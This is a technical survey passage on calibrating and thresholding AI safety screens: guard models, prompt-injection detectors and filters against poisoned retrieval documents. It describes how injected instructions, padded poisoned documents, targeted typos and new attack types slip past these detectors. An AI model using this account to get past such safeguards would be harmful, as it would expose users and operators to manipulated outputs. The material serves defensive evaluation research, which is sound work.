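The robust rule lost 2% to 4% on ordinary data and gained 5% to 7% in the worst case for trusting the prediction. If these were the only two possibilities, the worst case would have to occur more than about 37% of the time with bicycles, and 45% with houses, for the robust rule to do better on average. All the altered outcomes satisfied the condition on the average error, but a real change in demand or house prices might not.

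### An interval of probabilities and a third action

Sometimes the operator has an interval for the probability on a single input instead of a limit on the model's error. Γ-minimax, the version of minimax cost for this case, picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost over Γ, the set of probabilities consistent with the evidence.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tests the probabilities given by TypeSafe's model, Jev. Porcedda wrote 365 true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities can be calculated from the information given, such as the number of objects of each kind in a collection. When Jev had to choose between the options "True" and "False", its probabilities were wrong by 0.236 on average. When it judged the same statements in its yes-or-no format, the average error was 0.082.

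Porcedda proposes that Jev behaves as if it assigned some probability to "uncertain", then dropped it and rescaled the rest. In one example, the hidden probabilities are 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false. Dropping "uncertain" gives 0.400/0.633 = 0.632, the probability of "true" that Jev would report. Keeping it gives an interval for the probability of "true", from 0.400 to 0.767.

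Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and passing the case to a slower process or a person costs 45. The last column applies minimax regret to the same interval:

| Action | Expected cost at 0.632 | Expected cost at 0.400 | Worst cost over the interval | Worst regret over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if true | 36.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Act as if false | 63.2 | 40.0 | 76.7 | 53.4 |
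| Defer | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 21.7 |

The reported probability favours acting as if the statement is true, while Porcedda's corrected probability of 0.400 favours acting as if it is false. Γ-minimax favours deferring. This rule compares actions only by their worst cost, which helps deferring because its cost is the same at every probability. Minimax regret favours acting as if the statement is true, by a small margin.

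The interval comes from a curve Porcedda fitted to Jev's answers, so it isn't a guarantee. Even on the questions used for the fit, the true probability was on average 0.07 outside the interval, so a worst case computed from the interval can miss the actual one. Correcting the "True" or "False" answers left an average error of 0.120, so asking in the yes-or-no format was simpler and more accurate. Porcedda notes that the results do not prove that Jev represents a third truth value.

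### Building the costs into the probability

Another response to uncertainty is to shift the probabilities in the safer direction. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* assigns one cost to each unit of overestimated risk and another to each unit of underestimation. In its example of 100 patients in five risk groups, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.0675. If underestimation is five times as costly as overestimation, the expected calibration cost is 0.1275. More than half of that cost comes from ten patients whose predicted risk averaged 45% but whose actual cancer rate was 60%.

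The paper's main method, MetaCal, trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data to get a range of probabilities for each training example. It then trains a final model to predict a high value from each range, such as the 84th-lowest of 100 probabilities when the cost ratio is 5 to 1. This choice minimises the expected calibration cost if the range reflects the real uncertainty about the risk.

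MetaCal's output suits a patient who will read the number and might be falsely reassured by a low one. A system should not compare that output with $t^*$, because doing so counts the cost of a miss twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold. Suppose underestimation costs 19 times as much as overestimation, and 90 of the 100 classifiers give an input a probability of 0.02 while the other ten give it 0.08. MetaCal outputs the 95th-lowest value, 0.08, so a system with a threshold of 0.05 would block the input, although the average estimate is only 0.026.

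Compared with no recalibration, MetaCal lowered the calibration cost of decision trees on all five tabular datasets, for example from 0.082 to 0.058 on breast-cancer diagnoses. With random forests, it lowered the cost on four of the datasets but raised it from 0.060 to 0.125 on credit-card defaults.

Isotonic regression, which ignores these costs, often did much worse than no recalibration. With decision trees, it raised the cost on the credit-card data from 0.010 to 0.450. Much of this poor performance may come from fitting isotonic regression to the classifier's scores on its own training data, which are a poor basis for recalibration. The researchers describe holding back separate data only for the methods that rescale the log-odds.

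The costs may also be uncertain. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) designs a training loss for a set of possible distributions of the threshold. This loss minimises the largest possible ratio of decision regret to excess training loss. In two synthetic experiments, the guaranteed bound on this ratio improved, but the trained models did not consistently make better decisions.

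### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An operator usually measures $\alpha$ on ordinary traffic. An attacker can make that value wrong by adding harmful inputs at one score or by sending only the riskier kind of input. If 30 of 1,000 inputs with a score of 0.03 are harmful and the operator trusts a limit of $\alpha = 0.02$, the frequency of harm at that score should never exceed 0.05. Adding 22 harmful inputs raises it to 52 of 1,022, or about 0.051.

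Decision calibration fails in the same way. If an attacker adds 50 harmful inputs to the 1,000 that the system allows, 63 of the 1,050 are harmful. The cost of trusting the scores rises from 247 to 1,197, while blocking all 1,050 inputs would cost 987. In Kiyani and colleagues' worst case, an excess of harm at one score had to be offset at another, but an attacker can add harmful inputs without offsetting them.

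An operator can allow for this by raising only the upper end of the interval. If up to 5% of the inputs at any score could be added attacks, the highest possible frequency of harm rises, but the lowest stays the same because there may be no attack. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the midpoint rule then lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.026.

When inputs may have been altered, the same rule lowers the threshold by less than the attacker's whole budget. Suppose the scores were correct before the attack, and an attacker with a budget of 2.5 in log-odds may have altered every input of a given kind. The frequency of harm at a given score then lies between that score and a risk 2.5 higher in log-odds. The midpoint of this range reaches 0.05 at a score of about 0.008, so the threshold is about 0.008, whereas subtracting the whole budget would make it 0.004. The higher threshold causes fewer false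 alarms but lets some altered inputs through.

Even when attacks are limited to a small share of all traffic, they can make up a large share of the inputs at one score. If a system receives 10,000 inputs and 100 are attacks, the attacker can give all 100 a score that only 100 ordinary inputs share. About half of the inputs at that score are then harmful. The MCE is close to 0.5, and Rothblum and Yona's rule for the MCE blocks everything.

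A limit on the ECE is more robust to attacks, because the ECE averages over all traffic. Added attacks that make up 1% of the total can raise the ECE by at most about 0.01. Altering inputs that were already in the traffic can raise it by up to twice their share, since this affects calibration at both their old scores and their new ones. If the ordinary ECE is 0.02, adding attacks that make up 1% of the total raises it to at most 0.03, and the threshold for the screening system stays at 0.05. The worst-case regret still rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per input, and no other fixed threshold can guarantee less.

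## Setting the threshold from labelled data

The minimax rules need a limit on the calibration error, which an operator often has to guess. An operator with a labelled sample can instead try a threshold on the sample, count the harmful inputs it would have allowed, and keep the threshold only if the count is low enough. The scores then have to rank the inputs usefully but need not be correct probabilities.

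### The false omission rate

The false omission rate is the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. If the screening system, with $t^* = 0.05$, allows 1,000 inputs and 30 are harmful, the rate is 3%. Hoessly's condition for doing better than blocking everything is that this rate is below $t^*$.

That doesn't make the threshold optimal, because an average of 3% can still hide riskier inputs that the system should block.

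The missed-attack rate is the share of harmful inputs that the system allows, whereas the false omission rate is the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and allows 95% of harmless inputs. If half of all inputs are attacks, its false omission rate is 9.5%. If 1% are attacks, the rate is about 0.1%. A false omission rate measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

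*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies the missed-attack rate instead. Its language models answer only "block" or "allow", so the operator has no score to threshold and chooses among system prompts. A change in the base rate doesn't affect the certificate if the attacks stay the same. But without the base rate, the operator can't tell whether the remaining misses do more harm than the false alarms.

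### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator chooses a limit $r$ on the false omission rate and a probability $\delta$ of certifying a threshold that exceeds it. The version that tests thresholds in a fixed order works like this:

1. List the candidate thresholds from lowest to highest before looking at the labelled sample.
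2. For the lowest threshold, count the $n$ sample inputs that score below it and the $k$ harmful ones among them.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer harmful inputs if the true rate were exactly $r$:

$$p\text{-value} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i}.$$

4. If this is at most $\delta$, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the highest certified threshold, or block everything if there is none.

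Here is an example with $r = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Threshold | Allowed | Harmful among them | Observed rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 | certify |
| 0.02 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.036 | certify |
| 0.05 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 0.15 | stop |
| 0.10 | 800 | 39 | 4.9% | – | not tested |

The operator uses a threshold of 0.02. The observed rate at a threshold of 0.05 is also below the limit, but a threshold with a true rate of 5% would produce an observed rate this low about 15% of the time.

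The procedure can certify a threshold that exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most $\delta$, however long the list is. Without a fixed order, the operator can divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction), but this makes each test much stricter. *ShiftGuard* (2026) used this correction to certify image classifiers, testing 315 rules at once, and got error rates of about 2% when the target was 5%.

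Poor calibration does not invalidate this guarantee. If the model also ranks inputs badly, the procedure certifies only low thresholds or none, and the operator gets more false alarms.

### Why a point estimate fails about half the time

A simpler method takes the highest threshold whose observed rate is within the limit. In the table this is 0.10, with an observed rate of 4.9%. With 800 allowed inputs, the standard error of that rate is about 0.8 percentage points, so a margin of 0.1 points is almost no evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

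The problem arises because the search keeps raising the threshold until the observed rate reaches the limit. The true rate is therefore usually close to the limit too, and sampling error is about as likely to put the true rate above the limit as below it. Brom and Weigang (2026) give this argument in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and call it heuristic, because the estimates at neighbouring thresholds depend on each other. The argument doesn't apply when the limit is so loose that even allowing every input would satisfy it.

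Simulations support the argument. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, chose thresholds from 200 labelled cases with a limit of 5%. The point-estimate rule exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the base rate. A certified rule based on the same binomial calculation never exceeded it, but accepted almost nothing, because 200 cases were too few to certify such a strict limit with an imperfect detector.

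### Tests on typed decision models

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, October 2026) compares three ways of setting a threshold. The naive rule sets it equal to the risk limit. This is safe if the scores are calibrated, because when every allowed input has a risk below 5%, their average risk must be below 5% too. The empirical rule uses the point estimate, and the third rule is Learn Then Test with $\delta = 0.10$.

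They used six datasets. Two contained harmful messages, one prompt injections and one records of AI agents' actions. In the other two, the model decided which documents to discard, and a miss meant discarding a relevant one. With up to eight models per dataset and six limits from 5% to 50%, there were 282 settings. Some rules found no threshold in some settings, or allowed nothing in the test data, so the table counts only settings with a measurable rate:

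| Rule | Settings with a measurable rate | Over the limit on test data | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 73 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 9 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 3 points |

A model called Span-01 exceeded the limit by the most, on one of the message datasets. The limit was 5%, but 78% of the few messages the model allowed were harmful.

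Jev's calibration error ranged from 0.034 on one message dataset to 0.29 on scientific documents, so measuring it on one task would have been a poor guide to the other. With a limit of 15%, the naive rule was too lax on the documents, where 22.8% of those it discarded were relevant. It was stricter than necessary on the messages, where it allowed 68.7% of the harmless ones, while the threshold from Learn Then Test allowed 96.8% and still met the limit.

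A low calibration error did not guarantee a certificate. On a set of programming questions and documents, the smallest Kev model had an expected calibration error of 0.051 before fine-tuning and 0.160 after. With the 15% limit, only the fine-tuned version received a certificate, because it was much better at ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Across all datasets and limits, fine-tuning raised the number of certified settings from 13 to 31 of the 36.

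Learn Then Test certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At the 5% limit the screening system needs, it certified a threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset, though none of the ten exceeded the limit. These test sets were 44% to 67% positive. Ordinary traffic usually contains far less harm, so the same models would have much lower false omission rates there.

Brom and Weigang tested a closely related promise, with wrong answers in place of harmful inputs: that at least 95% or 99% of the answers a system accepts without human review are correct. In their main test, Jev or one of several versions of Laya read requests to a digital assistant and chose the user's intention from five options. They treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, chose a threshold on each sample, and checked it against all 2,000.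 They counted a promise as broken if it failed in clearly more than 5% of the draws.

In 190 such evaluations across models, languages and subjects, the guarantee failed 147 times with thresholds chosen by point estimate and never with thresholds chosen by Learn Then Test. The Learn Then Test thresholds sent more cases to people. On average, Jev decided 478 of every 1,000 cases alone, compared with 659 under the point-estimate thresholds, and Laya without fine-tuning decided 89, compared with 277.

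### How many examples a rare harm requires

If none of the $n$ allowed examples is harmful, the p-value is $(1-r)^n$. It is at most $\delta$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

For 95% confidence, this is close to $3/r$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table sets the limit equal to $t^*$, the loosest limit that still does at least as well as blocking everything:

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Limit $r = t^*$ | Allowed examples needed, none harmful | Allowed examples needed, one harmful |
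|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If a miss is ten times as costly, setting the threshold therefore requires about ten times as many labelled examples. Only examples that score below the threshold count toward this number, and most of them are harmless, so reviewers must read thousands of ordinary messages to find one or two harmful ones.

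Even these figures are optimistic, because a good filter still lets some harm through. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is half that. With 3,000 allowed examples, one or two will typically be harmful, so the filter will fail the test. A slightly better than even chance of certifying this filter requires about 10,500 examples.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, where evaluators send harmful prompts and count harmful answers. A test with no harmful answers is better at distinguishing between high harm rates than between low ones. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

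For rare harms, Kaur recommends methods that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply, instead of longer lists of prompts. A skilled attack might succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, while in a prompt test the unsafe model might fail on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000. A single unsuccessful attack would then be as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean results from the prompt test. Such attacks can help an operator find out whether a system has a weakness, but they can't replace the random sample, because they don't show how often harm occurs in traffic.

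### When future inputs differ from the sample

Learn Then Test assumes that the labelled examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same population. The p-value accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for a later change in the population.

A small change in the data can be enough to break a guarantee that relies on a calibrated threshold. Brom and Weigang calibrated thresholds on their 2,000 requests and tested them on about 3,000 new requests per language from the same collection. One fine-tuned version of Laya had an overall accuracy of 97.5% on the old requests and 96.5% on the new ones. For that version, a guarantee of 99% accuracy among accepted answers, calibrated with Learn Then Test, failed on the new requests in 30% of the draws. The guarantee also failed in one of the other five cases they checked, though by much less.

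Changing the language had a larger effect. Jev's threshold was calibrated on English requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be correct, then applied to translations of those requests in 51 other locales. It met that target in 8 of them. In English, 96.2% of accepted answers were correct, 1.2 points above the target. The target was met in every locale where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and missed wherever it fell by 1.2 or more. Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.030 in any locale, so an operator who monitored only calibration would not have noticed the failures.

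Ordinary typing errors also caused guarantees to fail. Brom and Weigang calibrated thresholds on clean text, then added typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, with or without other changes such as missing punctuation. The 95% guarantee failed in 9 of 12 such tests for Jev and in 11 of 12 for a fine-tuned Laya. A single typo chosen to do the most damage changed the fine-tuned model's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Among all the decisions that Brom and Weigang could change with a few typos, the median probability before the attack was 0.9999, so the model's stated confidence did not indicate the risk.

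An attacker has a reason to make the population differ from the sample in the worst direction. Added attacks break this guarantee just as they break a limit on the calibration error. At the certified threshold of 0.02, nine more harmful inputs among the 400 allowed inputs would push the rate over 5%. Harmful inputs with such low scores may be rare in the labelled sample, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. The same problem arises for prompt-injection detectors whenever attackers switch to a new kind of attack.

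A larger sample of the old traffic doesn't protect against an attack. It reduces the sampling error, so the operator can certify a threshold whose true rate is closer to the limit. The system then blocks fewer harmless inputs, but a smaller increase in the rate during an attack is enough to exceed the limit.

Zhou and Wang show that whether a certified threshold keeps errors within its limit depends heavily on the inputs. They calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on four image generators and tested it on three others, with a limit of 20% on the share of fakes among the accepted images. When the test included at most one of the three generators that were hardest to detect, the share of fakes never exceeded the limit. It exceeded the limit in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. The certified limit is therefore unreliable against an attacker who can choose the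 generator, because they will choose one that is hard to detect.

One remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In a simulation with a 10% limit, this cut the share of runs over the limit from 27% to 1%, but it cut the share of inputs the system accepted from 62% to 2%. The method also gives no guarantee for a group missing from the calibration data.

The operator can also recalibrate regularly. In a simulated stream of requests, Brom and Weigang introduced new subjects partway through and checked whether each later block of 500 requests met a 95% guarantee. With a fixed threshold, 94% of these blocks fell short. Rerunning Learn Then Test on every block reduced this to 37%, but people had to label about 300 of every 1,000 requests. Some of those labels must come from a random sample of allowed inputs, because reviewing only blocked inputs can't reveal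 misses.

Recalibration is harder when attackers respond to the threshold, as in the screening game. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends the guarantee to this case, where the limit must hold for the population that results from the chosen threshold. The operator usually doesn't know that population in advance.

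## What tests of prompt-injection detectors found

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's request. A detector first scores the text, and the system passes it to the model only if the score is below a threshold.

### A threshold carried over to new attacks

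Operators choose the threshold on a test set, but attackers keep inventing attacks that the test set doesn't contain. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the effect on three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each one, Biswas set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts. The resulting thresholds were very low, at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of input. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed, followed by the share of harmless inputs it flagged:

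| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection typed as a prompt (used to set the threshold) | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Jailbreak | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Scam or misinformation inserted in a document | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Instruction in a document that changes the model's task | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |

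All three detectors did well on jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules), which resemble the data the detectors were built for. But they missed more than half of the attacks in the first row, before anything had changed. The false-alarm rate changed too. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of the same problem in jailbreak detectors, because curated harmless prompts can differ a lot from what real users write.

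Many of the missed attacks would have worked. Biswas gave the documents with injected instructions to two small language models that had no other defence, and 41% of the attacks succeeded on one and 43% on the other. The attacks a detector had missed succeeded about as often as those it had caught.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Biswas's test, in the last row of the table, used 150 attacks and 778 harmless documents, which is probably a much higher share of attacks than in ordinary traffic. Hoessly's two conditions, applied with the screening system's costs, show that the larger Prompt Guard does better than allowing everything only if more than 2.4% of documents contain this kind of attack, and better than blocking everything only if fewer than 6.1% do. ProtectAI-v2 flagged a smaller share of these attacks than of harmless documents, so it does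 worse than one of those two policies however common attacks are.

### How low the missed attacks scored

Biswas's main measure, severity, is the average of one minus the score over the $m$ attacks that the detector missed:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{missed}}(1-s_i).$$

If a detector misses two attacks with scores of 0.01 and 0.03, its severity is 0.98. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00, whether the detector missed 8% of the attacks or 97%. Biswas concludes that whenever these detectors miss an attack, they classify it as harmless with near certainty.

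Much of this follows from the low thresholds. A missed attack scores below the threshold $t$, so its severity is always above $1-t$. For the larger Prompt Guard, this alone guarantees a severity above 0.996, and the measured values were 0.998 and 0.999. Biswas acknowledges this limit and adds that the average missed attack scored 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold. A factor of 2 is small, about 0.7 in log-odds, which is the distance between scores of 0.05 and 0.026.

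If the system can only block or allow, a missed attack causes the same loss however low its score. How low the score is matters when the system sends uncertain cases to a person, because an attack scored near zero won't be among them.

### Why the overall calibration error can stay low

The usual expected calibration error (ECE) pools attacks and harmless inputs. Biswas proves that this pooled ECE can be close to zero even when a detector is badly wrong about every attack it misses:

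1. Suppose a test set has $N$ inputs, and the detector gives $m$ attacks a score of at most $e$.
2. Take one score bin with $n_b$ inputs, including $m_b$ of these attacks. If the $m_b$ attacks had been harmless, the harmful fraction in the bin would have been lower by $m_b/n_b$. They can therefore widen the gap between that fraction and the average score by at most $m_b/n_b$.
3. ECE weights each gap by $n_b/N$, so the attacks add at most $m_b/N$ in this bin and at most $m/N$ in total.
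4. Adding harmless inputs with accurate low scores increases $N$ but not $m$, so $m/N$ approaches zero.
5. Severity averages over the missed attacks alone, so it stays at or above $1-e$.

For example, ten attacks with a score of 0.001 can add at most 0.01 to the ECE of 1,000 inputs and at most 0.0001 to the ECE of 100,000 inputs. Their severity is 0.999 in both cases.

On documents with scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a low pooled ECE of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. It gave the attacks an average score of 0.093, when the correct score was always 1. The pooled ECE was low mainly because only 60 of the 838 documents, or 7.2%, were attacks. Multiplying 0.907 by 0.072 gives 0.065, which is close to the pooled figure.

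The figure of 0.907 measures error on the attacks alone, so it isn't a calibration error in the usual sense. A model that gave all 838 documents a score of 0.072, the share that were attacks, would be perfectly calibrated, but its error on the attacks would be 0.93. The Prompt Guard model still caught 78% of these attacks because its threshold was only 0.004.

A fairer check uses only the documents the detector allowed. About 665 were harmless and 13 (1.9%) were attacks, although every one scored below 0.004. For instructions that change the model's task, 104 of about 769 allowed documents (13.5%) were attacks. The scores were therefore too low by a factor of more than 4 in the first case and more than 30 in the second. If only 1% of all documents contained the second kind of attack, about 0.8% of the allowed documents would contain one. The scores would still be too low, but a system with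 a threshold of 0.05 would be right to allow those documents as a group.

### Harmful wording and embedded instructions

Biswas attributes these results to the detectors responding to harmful-sounding content rather than to embedded instructions. To test this, Biswas compared harmful-sounding and innocuous-sounding instructions, each presented alone and inside an ordinary document. A detector that recognised injection should score an instruction higher inside a document, where it doesn't belong, than on its own.

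The explanation fits the larger Prompt Guard best. When the instructions stood alone, it gave the harmful-sounding ones an average score of 0.105 and the innocuous-sounding ones 0.001. Inside a document, the innocuous-sounding ones still averaged only 0.005. ProtectAI-v2 scored the innocuous-sounding instructions higher when they stood alone, with an average of 0.523 compared with 0.226 for the harmful-sounding ones. Inside a document, its average for the innocuous-sounding ones fell to 0.070. A further test showed that the ordinary text around the instruction caused this drop, not the extra length. The smaller Prompt Guard hardly distinguished the two kinds of wording. All three detectors are therefore weak against embedded instructions, but probably not all for the same reason.

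Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, offers another explanation: a detector works on inputs that have the same form as its training data. Liu tested fifteen detectors, including several from 2026, on the outputs of tools that AI agents use, such as calendars and bank records, and on BIPIA, the collection from which Biswas took the document attacks. For each test, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs. These are the shares of attacks that four of them caught:

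| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tools) | τ-bench (customer-service tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Prismor (2026) | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 38% | 82% | 100% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA barely predicted its rank on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its BIPIA score. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used with τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Training on those prompts didn't help PIGuard detect the instructions inside tool outputs, where it caught 52% of the ones it was trained on and 56% of the others.

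Liu's results also limit how far Biswas's can be generalised. The larger Prompt Guard missed most of the task-changing instructions in Biswas's documents but caught most of the AgentDojo attacks, which all tried to make the agent do something consequential. Biswas's document tests used only 60 and 150 attacks, all taken from one collection and placed at the end of the document. All three detectors date from 2024 or 2025.

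Newer detectors can be much more useful. At the screening system's costs, and with the results Horizon-Labs' detector had on AgentDojo, using it would be better than allowing everything once about one in 1,560 tool outputs contained an attack. This estimate is a best case, because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test. The attacks were also not adapted to the detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits.

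### When a detector ranks well but decides badly

A threshold can fail because the scores no longer separate attacks from harmless inputs, or because it is set in the wrong place. Biswas found both problems. When Biswas reset the three detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the task-changing instructions, so no threshold with few false alarms would have helped. A general language model asked to judge the same documents ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.91. With the threshold carried over from ordinary prompts, it still missed 80% of the attacks but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks.

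The length of a document alone can put a threshold in the wrong place. Some detectors divide a long document into overlapping passages and flag it if any passage scores above the threshold. If each of $N$ passages has an independent chance $q$ of a false alarm, the chance for the whole document is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a 2,000-word document with 402 passages, where a 1% false-alarm rate per passage produces a 98% false-alarm rate for the whole document. The paper's detector still ranked documents of this length almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, so the remedy is a stricter threshold for longer documents.

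Even retraining the same detector can change the best threshold. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that worked best on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

The most detailed study of this problem, Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), tested defences against poisoned documents. Many systems answer a question by retrieving relevant documents and giving them to a language model. An attacker can plant a document with a false answer, and a filter tries to remove it before the model reads it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* compared ten such defences on general, medical, financial and legal collections, each with 21,000 to 34,000 documents. It used 40 test questions per collection and retrieved ten documents for each question.

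The researchers used Elkan's formula to set a cost-based threshold, with a miss costing 1 to 20 times as much as a false alarm. Their cost model can also include a cost for human review.

Kumar and Sahaym's own trained filter caught every poisoned document in the original medical set without a false alarm. The poisoned documents were easy to spot because they repeated the target question word for word and were much shorter than genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym then padded them with meaningless filler to the length of genuine documents. The filter still separated poisoned from harmless documents well, with an AUC of 0.953, but at its deployed threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned ones. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless documents would have missed 32.1% of the poisoned ones. At the screening system's costs, moving to that threshold is worthwhile once about 0.4% of retrieved documents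 are poisoned.

As in Biswas's study, the filter in this test scored attacks near zero. Here, though, the ECE was high, at 0.471, because nearly half of the retrieved medical documents were poisoned, compared with 7% attacks in Biswas's set. At a base rate of one poisoned document in a thousand, the same misses would add at most 0.001 to the ECE.

When Kumar and Sahaym removed both giveaways, the AUC fell to 0.503, no better than chance, so moving the threshold could no longer help. They call this "signal collapse" and the earlier failure "calibration collapse". On general-knowledge questions, removing the repeated question alone lowered the AUC of RAGuard, a published filter they reimplemented, from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised its miss rate from 19% to 76%. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, at least 8 used poisoned documents that contained the question, and 12 gave no false-alarm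 rate for the threshold in use.

An easy benchmark can also make it impossible to tell whether a cost-based threshold helps. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, the cost-based threshold and a threshold of one half gave the same decision on every document. In five of these, the two errors had equal costs, so both thresholds were one half. In the other seven, no scores fell between them. The cost-based threshold did help where scores were more spread out. On legal documents with matched lengths, it reduced the total cost per 1,000 questions from 4,195 to 2,585.

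The 98.6% miss rate comes from a single filter that Kumar and Sahaym built, and its failure was avoidable. In a separate run, leaving out document length as a feature cut the miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6%. A different type of model with the same features missed nothing, but it also failed once both giveaways were gone. Kumar and Sahaym generated the poisoned documents from templates, except for one set of passages released by an attack's creators. The templated documents are probably easier to detect than real ones.

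### Calibration of newer guard models

Guard models screen prompts and responses for harmful content in general, not just for injected instructions. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of 13 of them on seven datasets. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones, but its average ECE was 0.138. Llama Guard 4 had 0.127 and WildGuard 0.109. The lowest was 0.088, for the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard. ECE also varied widely between datasets, from 0.03 to 0.27 for Qwen3Guard and from 0.02 to 0.16 for LLaDA-Guard, so an operator can't assume that a published figure applies to their own traffic.

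LLaDA-Guard estimates a text's log-likelihood if it were harmful and if it were harmless, and uses the difference as its score. It converts the score to a probability by assuming that half of all inputs are harmful. If only 1% are, the operator should add the prior log-odds, −4.6, to the score. To block only inputs whose corrected probability of harm is above 0.05, or −2.94 in log-odds, the system should then block those with an original score above about 1.65, which the model reports as a probability of 0.84.

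*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that a model with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still miss many harmful inputs, even when such inputs are common. The test used about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five general-purpose models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items.

All the general-purpose models were overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by a fitted constant, a method called temperature scaling, reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This leaves the model's decisions unchanged, as Hu notes, but only at a threshold of one half. With OLMo's constant of 2.7, an original probability of 0.99 becomes 0.84, so a system that blocks at 0.84 would make different decisions before and after the correction.

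Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on six of the seven benchmarks. The last two columns apply the screening system's costs to the measured error rates, for 10,000 inputs:

| Guard | ECE | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Cost if 1% are harmful | Cost if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.076 | 16.7% | 18.7% | 2,170 | 3,360 |
| WildGuard | 0.092 | 10.9% | 13.1% | 1,500 | 2,280 |
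| Llama Guard 3 | 0.155 | 34.5% | 4.8% | 1,130 | 3,730 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.178 | 50.2% | 3.8% | 1,330 | 5,130 |
| Allow everything | – | 100% | 0% | 1,900 | 9,500 |

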